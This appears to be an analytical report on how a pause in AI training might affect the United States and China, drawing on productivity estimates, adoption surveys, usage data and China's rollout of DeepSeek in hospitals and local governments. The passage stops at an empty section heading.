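A pause would free some of the compute that laboratories now use for training, and this could matter more to the country that is short of chips. In the example, B is behind after two years because it can serve at most 30% of its suitable work. To be ahead by then, it would need to serve at least 42%, which takes 40% more capacity. If B had been using 29% or more of all its compute for training, moving that compute to inference would be enough. A would free far more chips, but if it could already serve all the work its organisations wanted to give to AI, the extra chips would not raise its share. They would make AI cheaper or let each agent work for longer.

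We know little about how much compute a pause would free at the real companies. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American firms now spend more than half of their computing resources on techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024. It doesn't specify whether that is a share of all their compute or only of their training compute. If it is a share of all their compute, moving it all to inference during a strict pause would at least double the compute available for users.

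Chips used for reinforcement learning should be easy to switch to serving customers, because generating the attempts that the model learns from is already inference. The switch would require some software changes.

But a treaty that banned only large final training runs would free much less compute. Chinese laboratories such as MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on final runs, according to Epoch AI. If the treaty allowed experiments, researchers would keep those chips. Companies might also hold chips back to restart training the day a pause ended, and they would have more reason to if they feared rivals were doing the same.

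The ceiling depends on both the number of chips and how much work each one does. Chan says Chinese laboratories have concentrated on getting more work from each chip because they had to. They build models that use only some of their parameters for each word fragment, and DeepSeek has developed a form of attention, the step in which a model relates each part of a text to the others, that needs less calculation. Alibaba and Moonshot store each parameter in four bits, which saves memory, though using even fewer bits can reduce quality. A country that got twice as many uses from each chip would double its ceiling without new hardware. But American companies are working on the same methods, and laboratories publish many of them, so China's advantage in efficiency may be small.

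### What existing models could add to output

The example measures gains in arbitrary units. Converting them to gains for a national economy requires an estimate of how much existing models would add to output if organisations used them everywhere they could. Published estimates range from about 0.5% to about 20% over ten years.

Most of them use Hulten's theorem, named after the economist Charles Hulten. It holds that when a technology makes some tasks cheaper, national productivity rises by roughly those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the average cost saving. The economists disagree about both the share and the saving.

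Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expects AI to affect only about 4.6% of tasks profitably within ten years and to cut their cost by about 15% on average. Multiplying these gives the 0.71% that *Forecasting AI-Era Productivity* (2026) cites as his upper limit for current systems. *Socio-Economic Model of AI Agents* (2025) cites a lower figure, under 0.53%, based on the assumption that AI will save less on harder tasks. The 4.6% includes a judgement that firms will find it worthwhile to hand over only about a quarter of the tasks that AI could do. If they handed over all of them at the same saving, his method would give about 3%.

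McKinsey projects that generative AI will add 0.1% to 0.6% a year to labour productivity until 2040, as Qian and Liu report. That comes to about 1% to 6% over a decade.

In November 2025 Anthropic published a much higher estimate. It had Claude judge how long the tasks in about 100,000 conversations would have taken without AI, which gave an average time saving of about 80%. Extrapolated to the whole economy, that implied an extra 1.8 percentage points of US labour productivity growth a year for ten years, or about 20% in total. The estimate assumes that models do not improve, as would be the case during a pause. But it does not account for how slowly firms adopt AI, or for the time people spend checking and correcting the work after the conversation ends. Anthropic was also using its own product to measure that product's effect.

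*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* also estimates a national productivity gain of about 20% over ten years, but it assumes that models keep improving. It extends the 8% annual cut in task time, so that by the fifth year a task takes 66% as long as it does with today's models. Without that improvement, the same calculation gives about 9% if the national gain is proportional to the increase in workers' productivity, or about 14% if it is proportional to the time they save.

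| Estimate | Gain over ten years | Assumption about the models |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, lower figure | Under 0.53% | Current systems, smaller savings on hard tasks |
| Acemoglu, upper figure | 0.71% | Current systems |
| McKinsey | 1–6% | Generative AI as projected to 2040 |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, with models frozen | 9–14% (calculated here) | No improvement |
| Anthropic | About 20% | No improvement |
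| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | About 20% | Task time falls 8% a year |

The measured effects so far are closer to the bottom of the table. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) followed large American companies from 2016 to 2025 and found no significant link between adopting AI and revenue per employee. Most of that period came before models were good enough to do much office work, so the result is weak evidence of what current models could add. But it is consistent with the warning in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) that "exposure is not adoption, adoption is not productivity". The S&P 500 paper also cites firm-level research from 2002, which found that computers raised productivity when firms reorganised around them and that buying them was not enough, as Ding argued about the three engineers at OpenAI.

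This exposes a weakness in the small model, which gives every use of AI the same value. Organisations usually start with the jobs where a tool helps most. In customer support, for example, a study cited in *Socio-Economic Model of AI Agents* found that an AI assistant raised workers' output by 14% on average and by up to 34% for novices. Later uses are likely to be worth less. If the value of each further use fell steadily, from the full amount for the first task to nothing for the last, B would still lead after two years of a pause, but by 32.0 to 29.4, or 9% instead of 20%.

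With constant value per use, A's gain rises from 20 to 35.7 during the two years and B's from 17 to 42.8. B's gain therefore grows by about ten more units than A's, a tenth of what full adoption of A's model would bring. If full adoption added 20% to output, the highest estimate, B's economy would end the two years about two percentage points larger than if it had gained only as much as A. If full adoption added 0.71%, the difference would be less than a tenth of a point, too small to detect in economic statistics. China's official growth rate has lately exceeded America's by two or three points a year, so even the highest estimate equals about one year of the usual gap. If chips held B at 30%, A would instead gain the advantage, by about 1.4 points on the highest estimate.

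## Adoption in the United States and China in surveys and usage records

In the calculation, country B leads after a two-year pause because its organisations adopt AI faster than A's. Sources disagree on whether China resembles B. By one estimate, Americans are twice as likely as Chinese people to use AI, while by others, use is about equal in the two countries. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers counted different things, and some because foreign companies can't observe the use of Chinese apps.

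### Ding's diffusion deficit

Ding thinks China adopts technology more slowly than the United States. He says it has a "diffusion deficit", meaning it is much better at inventing technologies than at spreading them. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China’s Diffusion Deficit*, he compares China with the Soviet Union of the 1950s and 1960s. One study of nine fields of technology ranked the Soviet Union as the most successful country at pioneering innovations and the least successful at adopting them. *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding 2024) made the argument at greater length and concluded that China was "far from being a science and technology superpower".

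Most of his evidence concerns older digital technologies. He wrote that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt digital factories, industrial robots, smart sensors and industrial software, which firms use to design products and run production lines. He also cited an index of access to and use of digital technologies from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. China ranked 83rd, 67 places behind the United States.

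Some of this is out of date. Ding's figures imply that the United States ranked 16th, as it did in the 2017 edition of the index. The ITU did not publish another edition until 2023, so the ranking probably describes China in the mid-2010s. China had about 770 million internet users in 2017. It now has 1.1 billion, according to *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, an essay from the think tank CSIS. By 2024 China had more than five times as many factory robots as the United States, although it has nearly five times as many workers.

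The evidence on cloud computing (renting processing power and storage over the internet) is less outdated. CSIS still calls China's rate of cloud adoption relatively low. This matters for AI because a firm that already keeps its records in the cloud can connect them to a model there. A firm that keeps them on its own machines has to move them or run an open-weight model on site, which takes hardware and skilled staff. CSIS also notes that Google, Microsoft and Amazon hold more than half of the world market for cloud infrastructure, but their market share is weak evidence of how many firms use cloud services.

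Ding's most direct evidence on AI concerns skills. He counted the universities that could train an average AI engineer, which he defined as those with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference. For 2020 and 2021 he found 159 in the United States and 29 in China. He also thinks Chinese universities and companies exchange too little technical information. The gap in universities is large, but the count does not adjust for university size, and a single conference paper is weak evidence of good teaching. The count also predates ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022 and gave students everywhere a reason to learn these skills.

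In Sinica Podcast's *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*, the host later asked Ding whether China's powerful technology companies and enthusiasm for open source might be closing the deficit. They also discussed how he might revise the China chapter of his book and, separately, China's successes in spreading technologies that are not general-purpose. Ding had also treated these technologies separately in his essay, where he called high-speed rail and mobile payments exceptions to the overall trend. His remark to ECIPE about hospitals that announced DeepSeek for publicity suggests that he remained sceptical in 2025. He seems to have kept the theory of the deficit, though he may now think the deficit is smaller.

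### How many people use AI

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who used generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or code, during a given period. It starts with anonymous records from more than a billion Windows devices, according to THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). It then adjusts for other kinds of device, internet access and population. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) calls this the strongest measure available for comparing countries.

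On this measure the United States is well ahead of China but behind many smaller countries. The American share rose from 26.3% in the first half of 2025 to 31.3% in the first quarter of 2026, ranking 21st in the world. A Chinese news item, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), reports 33.0% for the second quarter. China's share was 15.4% in the first half of 2025, and IP CloseUp's *Surprise Stats* (2026), using later Microsoft data, puts it at 16%. The world average in early 2026 was 17.8%, so if Microsoft is right, Chinese people use AI slightly less than people elsewhere.

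Microsoft's 16% would be about 156 million people, but the Chinese government's count is more than four times higher. The government-controlled China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC) estimated that more than 700 million people in China, over half the population, used generative AI by the end of June 2026, according to Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026). CNNIC had counted 602 million at the end of 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Users of generative AI in China surges by over 100 million* (2026).

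Microsoft's figure for China is almost certainly too low. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million monthly users, according to 80,000 Hours, and Microsoft's total for all AI products in China is less than half that. Many Chinese people use AI on their phones, and some use it inside other apps. Tencent, for example, has built an AI agent into WeChat, a messaging app also used for payments and ordering food. Windows records capture little of this use, and the adjustment for other devices can't fully correct for this if phone users behave differently from computer users. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that Microsoft's coverage is thin in parts of China and its estimates there are less certain.

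CNNIC's figure could be too high. Xinhua's Chinese-language report, *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (王, 2026), describes it as an estimate. The announcement didn't specify how often or how recently a person must have used AI to be counted, so someone who asked a chatbot one question in the spring may count the same as someone who works with it all day. CNNIC also belongs to a government that has made AI adoption a national goal.

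Estimates of adoption depend heavily on the method. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 directly and reported in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (2025) that about 55% used generative AI that August, roughly twice Microsoft's figure for the period. If direct questions would also double Microsoft's figure for China, about a third of working-age Chinese people would be users, still well short of the half that CNNIC reports. Chinese phone apps and a generous definition of "user" could each explain part of the remaining difference.

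The closest comparison is therefore between the American survey of August 2025 and the Chinese estimate of June 2026, which suggest roughly similar levels of use. American use has probably risen since the survey, which came ten months before the Chinese estimate. The Chinese share covers the whole population, including children and retired people, so it probably understates use among working-age people. These differences bias the comparison in opposite directions, and neither country has a clear lead.

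The kind of work people do also affects these figures. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much working time existing AI could save in 141 countries, based on each country's mix of occupations. The share of white-collar jobs accounted for 91% of the variation in these estimates between countries. Estimated exposure to AI ranged from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg, and where it was 0.10 higher, the adoption rate measured by Microsoft was about 19 percentage points higher. Office and knowledge work makes up 61% of American employment.

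Murugan and colleagues could not include China because it does not publish detailed enough occupational data, but it has many more factory and farm workers than the United States. Some of the American lead in Microsoft's data may therefore reflect the kinds of jobs Americans do rather than their skill at adopting technology. This would still help the United States in a pause, because today's models are most useful for office work. China could also be adopting AI well in the jobs where AI is useful and still have a lower national rate.

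Anthropic and OpenAI also publish usage statistics by country, but neither sells its services in China. Their records are useful for comparing the United States with Britain or India, but not for judging Chinese adoption.

### What firms report

Firms matter more than consumers for national productivity, but comparable data on firms are scarcer. The best American series is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which covers about 1.2 million businesses. Until late 2025 it asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and roughly a tenth said yes. The bureau then changed the question to ask about use in any business function, such as marketing or accounting, and the share rose to about 18%. Over the next eight months it rose to 22%, about half the increase that came from the change of wording, according to the Federal Reserve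 Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026).

The nearest official figure for China is that more than 30% of large manufacturers use AI, which Ekonomist's *Çin yapay zekada hız kesmiyor* (2026), a Turkish magazine article, reports based on the state-run *China Daily*. In Chinese statistics, "large" often means any industrial firm with yearly revenue above 20 million yuan, or about $3 million. Even that low threshold leaves out the smallest firms, which make up most of the American sample. Small firms adopt new technology less, so the difference between 30% and 22% doesn't show that Chinese firms are ahead.

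CSIS describes two private surveys that asked the same questions in both countries:

- In July 2024 the American software company SAS and the research firm Coleman Parkes reported that 83% of Chinese organisations were using generative AI, against 65% of American ones. American organisations were slightly more likely to have fully implemented it. The survey covered about 1,600 decision-makers worldwide, so its national samples can't have been large.
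- In March 2025 the consulting firm McKinsey reported almost equal use, at 56% in Greater China and 57% in North America. "Greater China" usually includes Taiwan and Hong Kong, and "North America" includes Canada.

The McKinsey figures appear to describe respondents' own use of AI, not their firms' use. In Greater China, 25% of respondents regularly used AI only for work and 31% for both work and personal purposes, a total of 56%. In North America the shares were 15% and 42%, a total of 57%. Managers who agree to answer a consulting firm's questions about AI are probably more interested in it than most, and neither total measures how many employees use AI.

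The Chinese lead in the SAS survey may be real. *The U.S.-China AI gap has closed*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, says that people in Beijing and Shenzhen queued for help installing an AI agent. Janet Tang of the consultancy AlixPartners said Chinese companies increasingly set themselves internal targets for using AI. But such targets can also inflate survey results, because a manager who has to meet one has a reason to report that a department uses AI, whether or not its work has changed.

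### How fast adoption is growing

If adoption follows the same S-shaped curve and eventually reaches everyone, two readings from the same series are enough to calculate its rate. The calculation gave a rate of 0.4 a year for country A and 0.7 a year for country B.

| Series | Earlier reading | Later reading | Implied rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans aged 15–64 (Microsoft) | 26.3%, first half of 2025 | 33.0%, second quarter of 2026 | About 0.3 |
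| American firms (Census Bureau) | 18% | 22%, eight months later | About 0.4 |
| Chinese people aged 15–64 (Microsoft) | 15.4%, first half of 2025 | About 16%, early 2026 | About 0.1 or less |
| Chinese population (CNNIC) | 43%, December 2025 | 50%, June 2026 | About 0.6 |

The American estimates are close to country A's invented rate and to the 0.30 that Qian and Liu used. China resembles country B if CNNIC's figures are right. If Microsoft's are right, China is adopting far more slowly than the United States, and a pause would favour the Americans in every row of the calculation's table except perhaps the one where the follower's models can catch up. Microsoft's estimate of Chinese growth deserves less weight than its estimate of American growth because its records cover China poorly.

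User growth in China has slowed, according to CNNIC's figures. The Associated Press reported that the number of users grew by 142% during 2025, which means that China added about 350 million that year. It added about 100 million in the first half of 2026. The implied rate fell by about half, from 1.2 to 0.6, and could fall further if the remaining non-users are mainly the old, the rural poor and young children.

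All four series count users, but the calculation was about the share of suitable work that AI does. A country could sign up every citizen within a year and still take decades to reorganise its hospitals to use AI. If that share grows more slowly than the number of users, as Ding would expect, the real rates for both countries are lower than those in the table, and a short pause would change less.

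### Which country's models other countries use

A country's adoption of AI is different from the popularity of its models. CSIS notes that Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service. Airbnb, an American company, gets the productivity gain, while China gains influence over the software Airbnb builds on. Because Qwen is open-weight, Alibaba may earn nothing from this use. During a pause, a country would gain revenue, data and influence from the use of its models abroad, but its own productivity would depend on the use of AI at home.

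*U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, tracked visits to seven American and thirteen Chinese AI services from 135 countries. It used data from Similarweb, which estimates web traffic from a sample of devices. Monthly visits rose from 2.4 billion in April 2024 to nearly 8.2 billion in August 2025, when American services received about 93% and Chinese services about 6%.

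The 93% figure is almost no evidence about use inside China, because Similarweb's figures leave out phone apps. Chinese services received about 490 million website visits worldwide that month, and CNNIC counted 602 million Chinese users four months later. If those people had relied on websites, they would have averaged less than one visit a month, so most must have used apps. The data are better evidence about countries where people mostly use chatbots in a browser.

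They also leave out two other kinds of use. The first is access through an application programming interface (API), which companies often use to connect their own software directly to a model. Wang and Siler-Evans report that API access accounted for about 85% of Anthropic's revenue and 28% of OpenAI's, so leaving it out may miss a good deal of American business use. The second is the use of private copies of open-weight models, and leaving that out probably misses more Chinese use than American. Wang and Siler-Evans cite one rough count of models that people run on their own computers through a program called Ollama, in which Chinese and American models were about equal.

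Users can move between services quickly, as they did after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Visits to Chinese services rose from 136 million in December 2024 to 763 million in February 2025, and their share of the world total rose from 3% to 13%. Visits to Chinese services other than DeepSeek also kept growing. From January to August 2025, Chinese services had more than 10% of the traffic in 30 countries and more than 20% in 11. Their share rose from 5% to 35% in Yemen and from 0.4% to 4.4% in the United States. The largest gains came in Russia, the Middle East, Africa and South America. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with DeepSeek strongest in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus and growing quickly in Africa.

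Poorer countries moved towards Chinese services more than rich ones, but income explains little of the pattern. Wang and Siler-Evans found a correlation of −0.25 between a country's output per person and its use of Chinese models, which accounts for only about 6% of the variation. They tested three other explanations and rejected them all:

- Chinese companies charged a sixth to a quarter of American prices for API access, but about 98% of ChatGPT's users paid nothing, so most people never saw the difference.
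- Chinese models had largely caught up in the number of languages they supported.
- China had signed more AI agreements with other governments, but the two researchers doubt that embassies influence which chatbot people open.

That leaves quality as the most likely explanation. Wang and Siler-Evans think American models dominated until DeepSeek came close enough in performance for other considerations to matter, though they do not know which ones. If they are right, a pause that froze today's small gap would leave the world market open to both countries. The Chinese share fell from 13% to 6% within six months partly because use of American services kept growing, helped by ChatGPT's new image generator in March 2025. During a strict pause, American companies could not respond to a popular Chinese model with a better one, but they could still improve their apps.

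Chinese models have a much larger share of developers' requests through OpenRouter. They handled about 16% of OpenRouter's tokens in August 2025, according to Wang and Siler-Evans, and the Associated Press reported in spring 2026 that their weekly token total had passed that of American models. CNNIC also reported that the six most-used models on a "mainstream global AI usage ranking" were Chinese, according to Yicai Global's *China's AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026). That ranking is probably OpenRouter's, in which case it adds no independent evidence.

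OpenRouter's token counts leave out companies that buy directly from a model developer. They are also skewed towards cheap models, because people use those for long automated jobs that would cost too much on an expensive one. An agent processing files overnight can use more tokens than an office worker's chatbot does in months. The OpenRouter data therefore show that price-sensitive developers have moved to Chinese models, but not that most firms have.

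### Chinese open-weight models among developers, scientists and firms

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, measured kinds of open-weight model adoption that don't show up in web traffic. They counted how often developers copied the models' code on GitHub, the largest site for sharing software, how often researchers named the models in paper titles and abstracts, and how often inventors named them in American patent documents.

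On GitHub, developers in both countries copied new models at similar rates immediately after release. Copying then levelled off sooner in the United States, so Chinese developers made more copies in total. Around four American policy events, three of which were new export controls on chips, copying of AI software rose by an average of 0.143 copies per project per week in China and 0.012 in the United States. Jin and colleagues think the restrictions made models that Chinese developers could run and adapt themselves more attractive.

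The method for telling the two countries apart is crude, though. Jin and colleagues assigned every copy made before 18:00 to China and every later one to the United States. GitHub's public records use Coordinated Universal Time. If the researchers used it too, their "Chinese" hours include the whole European working day and the whole morning in New York. Some of China's lead probably comes from developers in Europe, India or the eastern United States. The difference around the policy events is harder to explain this way, unless Europeans also reacted to the export controls.

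For scientific papers, Jin and colleagues located researchers by institution, so this evidence doesn't depend on time zones. Researchers in China and the United States mentioned Chinese open-weight models at broadly similar rates. Among 46 companies whose staff publish AI research, 35 of them American, there was only a modest preference for models from their own country. A mention doesn't prove adoption, because a researcher may test a model once to compare it with others. But the figures show that American laboratories know the Chinese models well and that nationality hardly affects which models scientists study.

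American patents hardly ever mention Qwen or DeepSeek, although they often mention Llama, ChatGPT and Claude. Jin and colleagues attribute this to lawyers and compliance departments, and conclude that patents understate the role of Chinese models in American business. Timing could also explain part of the gap, because the patent office usually publishes an application about 18 months after filing, and DeepSeek became widely known only in January 2025. Jin and colleagues searched only American patents, so the comparison doesn't show which models Chinese inventors use.

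Their data on model quality support the earlier argument that open-weight models could keep improving under a loose treaty. They compared 189 official open-weight releases with 1,792 versions that others had adapted from them. In every size class, the best adapted versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals on standard tests, and small models gained the most. Some developers may have tuned their versions for those tests, so the gains in real work could be smaller.

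### Breadth and depth

Breadth of adoption is how many people or organisations use a technology, and depth is how much of their work they do with it. Nearly all the figures above measure breadth, but diffusion theory predicts that the large gains come from depth, when firms reorganise their work.

The best evidence of how deeply people in China use AI comes from CNNIC's questions about what they do with it. Global Times' *China's generative AI user base exceeds 700 million in H1* (2026) reports that 76% of users ask it questions, 47.8% make or edit images and video, 37.6% work with text, and 32.5% use it for work summaries, meeting notes or slides. That last group is roughly 230 million people, more than the entire American workforce. But writing meeting notes with AI is a shallow use that seldom changes how a firm operates. CNNIC also reports that the number of times people used AI assistants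 and office tools more than doubled in a year, so existing users may be using AI more often.

American data on depth of use are best for software. Microsoft counted 2.3 million code changes on GitHub involving AI agents in March 2026, up from 83,000 in May 2025, but the total is worldwide, with no breakdown for the United States or China. Programmers are also unusually quick to adopt AI. *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* contains Microsoft's first figures for American states and counties. Adoption varies among them, so a national average of 33% can hide places where few people use AI.

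McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of firms that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. This suggests that deeper use has not yet led to higher profits, which is consistent with Ding's expectation that firms take years to turn a new tool into higher output. However, a company can also raise its workers' productivity and pass the gain on to customers through lower prices. The figures are worldwide, so they don't show whether Chinese or American firms benefit more.

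To compare depth of adoption properly, researchers would need to ask firms of the same size and industry in both countries how many hours of work AI does, which procedures they have changed and how their output has changed as a result. No existing source does this for both countries. A pause would make such a survey more useful, because the results would no longer mix the effects of using a model better with those of getting a better model.

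### Who leads on each measure

| Measure | Who leads | How sure |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people using AI | China, with a total of more than 700 million users on CNNIC's count; CSIS derives 150 million against 58 million from Microsoft's 2025 data | High, since even the lowest estimate puts China ahead |
| Share of people using AI, from device records | United States, 33% to about 16% | Low, because coverage of China is poor |
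| Share of people using AI, from surveys and official estimates | About level, at 50–55% | Low, because dates, ages and definitions differ |
| Growth in the number of users | China on CNNIC's figures, United States on Microsoft's | Low |
| Organisations using generative AI, 2024 | China, 83% to 65% | Low, because the sample was small and the data are old |
| Managers using AI at work, 2025 | Level, 56% and 57% | Moderate for managers, low for firms as a whole |
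| Official figures for firms, 2026 | Not comparable, because China's figure covers only larger manufacturers | None |
| Cloud adoption | United States | Moderate, as CSIS and Ding agree but recent figures are scarce |
| Universities able to train AI engineers, 2020–21 | United States, 159 to 29 | High for the count, low as a guide to skills today |
| Visits to AI websites worldwide, August 2025 | American services, with 93% | High outside China, very low inside it |
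| Tokens on OpenRouter, 2026 | Chinese models | High for OpenRouter's users, low for companies that buy directly |
| Open-weight models in scientific papers | Researchers in both countries mention Chinese models at similar rates | Moderate, because mentions are not use |
| Depth of use in firms | Unknown | No comparable data |

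## How each country brings AI into industry and public services

Surveys measure how many hospitals and firms have AI, but rarely whether anyone relies on it. Case reports give better evidence of reliance, and one case resembles a training pause. In early 2025, hundreds of Chinese hospitals and government offices installed the same model, DeepSeek's R1, within a few months. Each had to get useful work out of a copy that would not improve unless somebody replaced it.

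### China's AI Plus programme

The State Council, China's cabinet, released its AI Plus policy in August 2025. It wants AI in science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation, according to CSET's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University. Eight government bodies followed in January 2026 with a plan for factories, which appears in English in CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). These are the main targets:

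| Programme | Deadline | Target |
|---|---|---|
| AI Plus | 2027 | Over 70% penetration of new smart devices and AI agents |
| AI Plus | 2030 | Over 90% penetration |
| AI Plus | 2035 | A fully "intelligent economy and smart society", with no figure |
| AI + Manufacturing | 2027 | 1,000 industrial agents, 500 typical uses, 100 datasets, 1,000 benchmark firms |

The State Council set the penetration targets without explaining how officials should measure them, and counting smart devices could make them easy to reach. The government's 2025 work report, quoted in China Brief's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments*, includes AI-enabled phones, computers and connected electric cars as smart devices. A family that replaces an old phone with an AI-enabled one could therefore add to the total even if nobody uses the AI features. The manufacturing targets are easier to check, but a ministry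 could meet all of them without any factory producing more.

The manufacturing plan addresses some of the obstacles that worry Ding. The ministries want teams of experts to visit factories, and they want to build up service companies that know both AI and industry. They encourage local governments to give firms vouchers for computing power and models, which is close to Ding's suggestion for small companies. CSET has also translated similar ministry plans for energy and for schools, the latter as the *“AI + Education” Action Plan*.

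The ministries want specialised models for every industrial sector, small models for niche jobs, and service companies that fine-tune models on a customer's data. A pause treaty that froze all weights would forbid most of that work, while one that covered only large new training runs would leave the plan almost intact.

Figures on results are rarer than figures on plans. Wei (2026), in *智赋制造 提质升级*, reports that the local office of China's statistics bureau surveyed 200 manufacturers in Hefei. AI had lowered costs at 44.0% of them, by an average of 7.1%, and a small minority had saved more than 20%. If the other firms saved nothing, the average saving across all 200 was about 3%. Wei doesn't specify which costs fell, so the saving could apply to a whole company or to one process.

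Hefei is home to the speech-recognition company iFlytek and spent 2.17 billion yuan (about $300 million) of public money on AI in five years, so most Chinese cities probably do worse. One of Wei's examples is a fibre maker that uses cameras to spot impurities and frayed edges. That kind of AI predates large language models, so the survey gives only a rough idea of what models like R1 add.

Some cities try to match buyers of AI with sellers. According to CSET, Xiamen published a list of more than 100 possible uses of AI in its own administration, with a contact for each so that companies could offer their products. Most involve searching records for mistakes or anomalies, though several district governments wanted surveillance tools. Wenzhou, a city of small private manufacturers, has a platform where firms can choose among more than 100 models and pay by use, according to a companion article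 to Wei's. Paying by use suits a small firm better than buying a server, because the firm can stop if the model doesn't help.

### Industrial robots

Robots are the best evidence that China can spread a technology quickly once its manufacturers want it. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, counted about 295,000 new industrial robots in China in 2024 and about 34,000 in the United States. China also had more robots relative to its manufacturing workforce in 2023, with 470 for every 10,000 employees against 295 in the United States. Ding's doubts about Chinese robot adoption in *China's AI Implementation Gap* were based on older reports, from 2019 and 2020.

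Language models are harder to adopt than robots because their value is harder to measure. Most robots repeat a programmed movement, such as a weld, so a manager can count the welds and compare the robot's cost with wages. Few managers can measure the value of a better-written report that way. Robots also go mainly into car and electronics plants, while much of what existing AI can do is office work. China's robots would matter more in a pause if engineers could use existing models to make them more flexible, since China has far more robots to upgrade than the United States.

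### The rush to install DeepSeek

DeepSeek published R1's weights in January 2025. Dang (2025) reported in *Local officials in China told to use DeepSeek AI* that in February, leaders in Zhengzhou and other cities told their staff to use DeepSeek to help make decisions.

By early March, 72 provincial and city governments had "fully deployed" the model, according to a count by the Chinese think tank Zhiding, cited in China Brief. Mainland China has about 360 governments at the provincial level and the level below, so this would be roughly one in five. Beijing's city government used the model to answer questions from people registering a business. Guiyang put it into a chatbot, a telephone hotline and an emergency dispatch system, and a city official claimed that it could help save lives.

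Chinese hospitals adopted AI just as fast. In *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues searched the websites and WeChat accounts of China's 100 top-ranked hospitals until late June 2025. They found 58 DeepSeek deployments at 48 of them. A hospital in Guangzhou announced the first on 10 February, three weeks after DeepSeek released R1. A month later there were 37 deployments at 33 hospitals (the paper's abstract mistakenly gives 37 hospitals).

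Estimates for the whole country are less reliable. *DeepSeek Deployed in 90 Chinese Tertiary Hospitals* (2025) covers large hospitals up to April, and China Innovation Watch, a newsletter, puts the total at more than 700 hospitals. China has nearly 40,000 hospitals, so even the larger figure is less than 2% of them.

Many buyers chose an "all-in-one machine", a server that comes with the model already installed. More than 30 Chinese manufacturers were selling them by March, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech firms from Huawei to Inspur push ‘all-in-one’ DeepSeek AI servers* (2025). The machines appeal to buyers because they don't have to choose hardware or configure software, and sensitive data never leave the building, according to *大模型一体机应用研究报告* (2025) from CAICT, a Chinese government research academy.

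The rush was close to a test of how one fixed model spreads, because the buyers all started with much the same model. All 26 hospital deployments that disclosed a version used R1. But a cautious hospital could still wait for a better model, which it couldn't do in a pause. The rush also took place in R1's first months, when nobody had much experience with it.

### How much people used it

The best evidence on use comes from a survey of medical professionals. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Application, Educational Value, and Ethical Concerns of DeepSeek in Healthcare*, surveyed 571 of them at 102 institutions in China. While 43.3% said their institution had installed DeepSeek, 80.4% of all respondents had never used it to write clinical notes, leaving 112 active users. About 247 respondents worked where DeepSeek was available, so even if all the active users were among them, fewer than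 half of those with access had used it for notes.

Liu and colleagues recruited through professional networks and online platforms, which probably attracted people interested in AI, so the true share of users could be lower. But the question covered only clinical notes, and a hospital may use DeepSeek to book appointments without its doctors using it. Of the hospital announcements that Jiang and colleagues studied, 50% mentioned clinical notes, 60% diagnosis and 48% appointments.

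Only 36% of those announcements mentioned any assessment before the model went into use, and none gave details of how the hospital had evaluated it. A clear description of the tests would have shown whether the hospital had a particular job in mind for the model.

No comparable survey covers local government, and the evidence there comes mainly from people who sold the machines. ChinAI's *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*, in which Ding translates and comments on a report by the Chinese technology site Leiphone, reports that from April 2025 enquiries from possible buyers fell from hundreds a day to little more than ten. Among the leading vendors, Leiphone found only one that had made a repeat sale, of two machines to a research institute.

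Repeat orders are a good sign of use because a customer who benefits has a reason to buy more. Leiphone's sources blamed weak repeat sales on problems that early buyers had run into, which had also made new buyers cautious, though some customers may have needed only one machine or moved to cheaper cloud services. Nobody has counted how many of the machines are in daily use, but the survey of doctors and the sales reports both suggest that well under half of the people with access used theirs regularly in the first year or so.

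AI built for a single medical task has been used more. The companion article to Wei's reports that half the medical institutions in a small official survey in Qingdao had AI products, and all of those used them to help with diagnosis, such as by reading scans. An imaging centre that serves 30 public hospitals in one district cut the time a doctor needed per case from 30–50 minutes to 5–8 minutes. These are a local government's success stories, and the article mentions no failures.

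Heavy use can also hide overreliance. Doctors in one part of Qingdao reportedly agreed with 99.95% of a diagnostic system's suggestions. The system might be very accurate, or the doctors might be approving its suggestions without thinking. Medical researchers quoted by the South China Morning Post warned that doctors could come to rely too much on DeepSeek, and that more careful doctors would have to check its answers under time pressure.

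### What held the installations back

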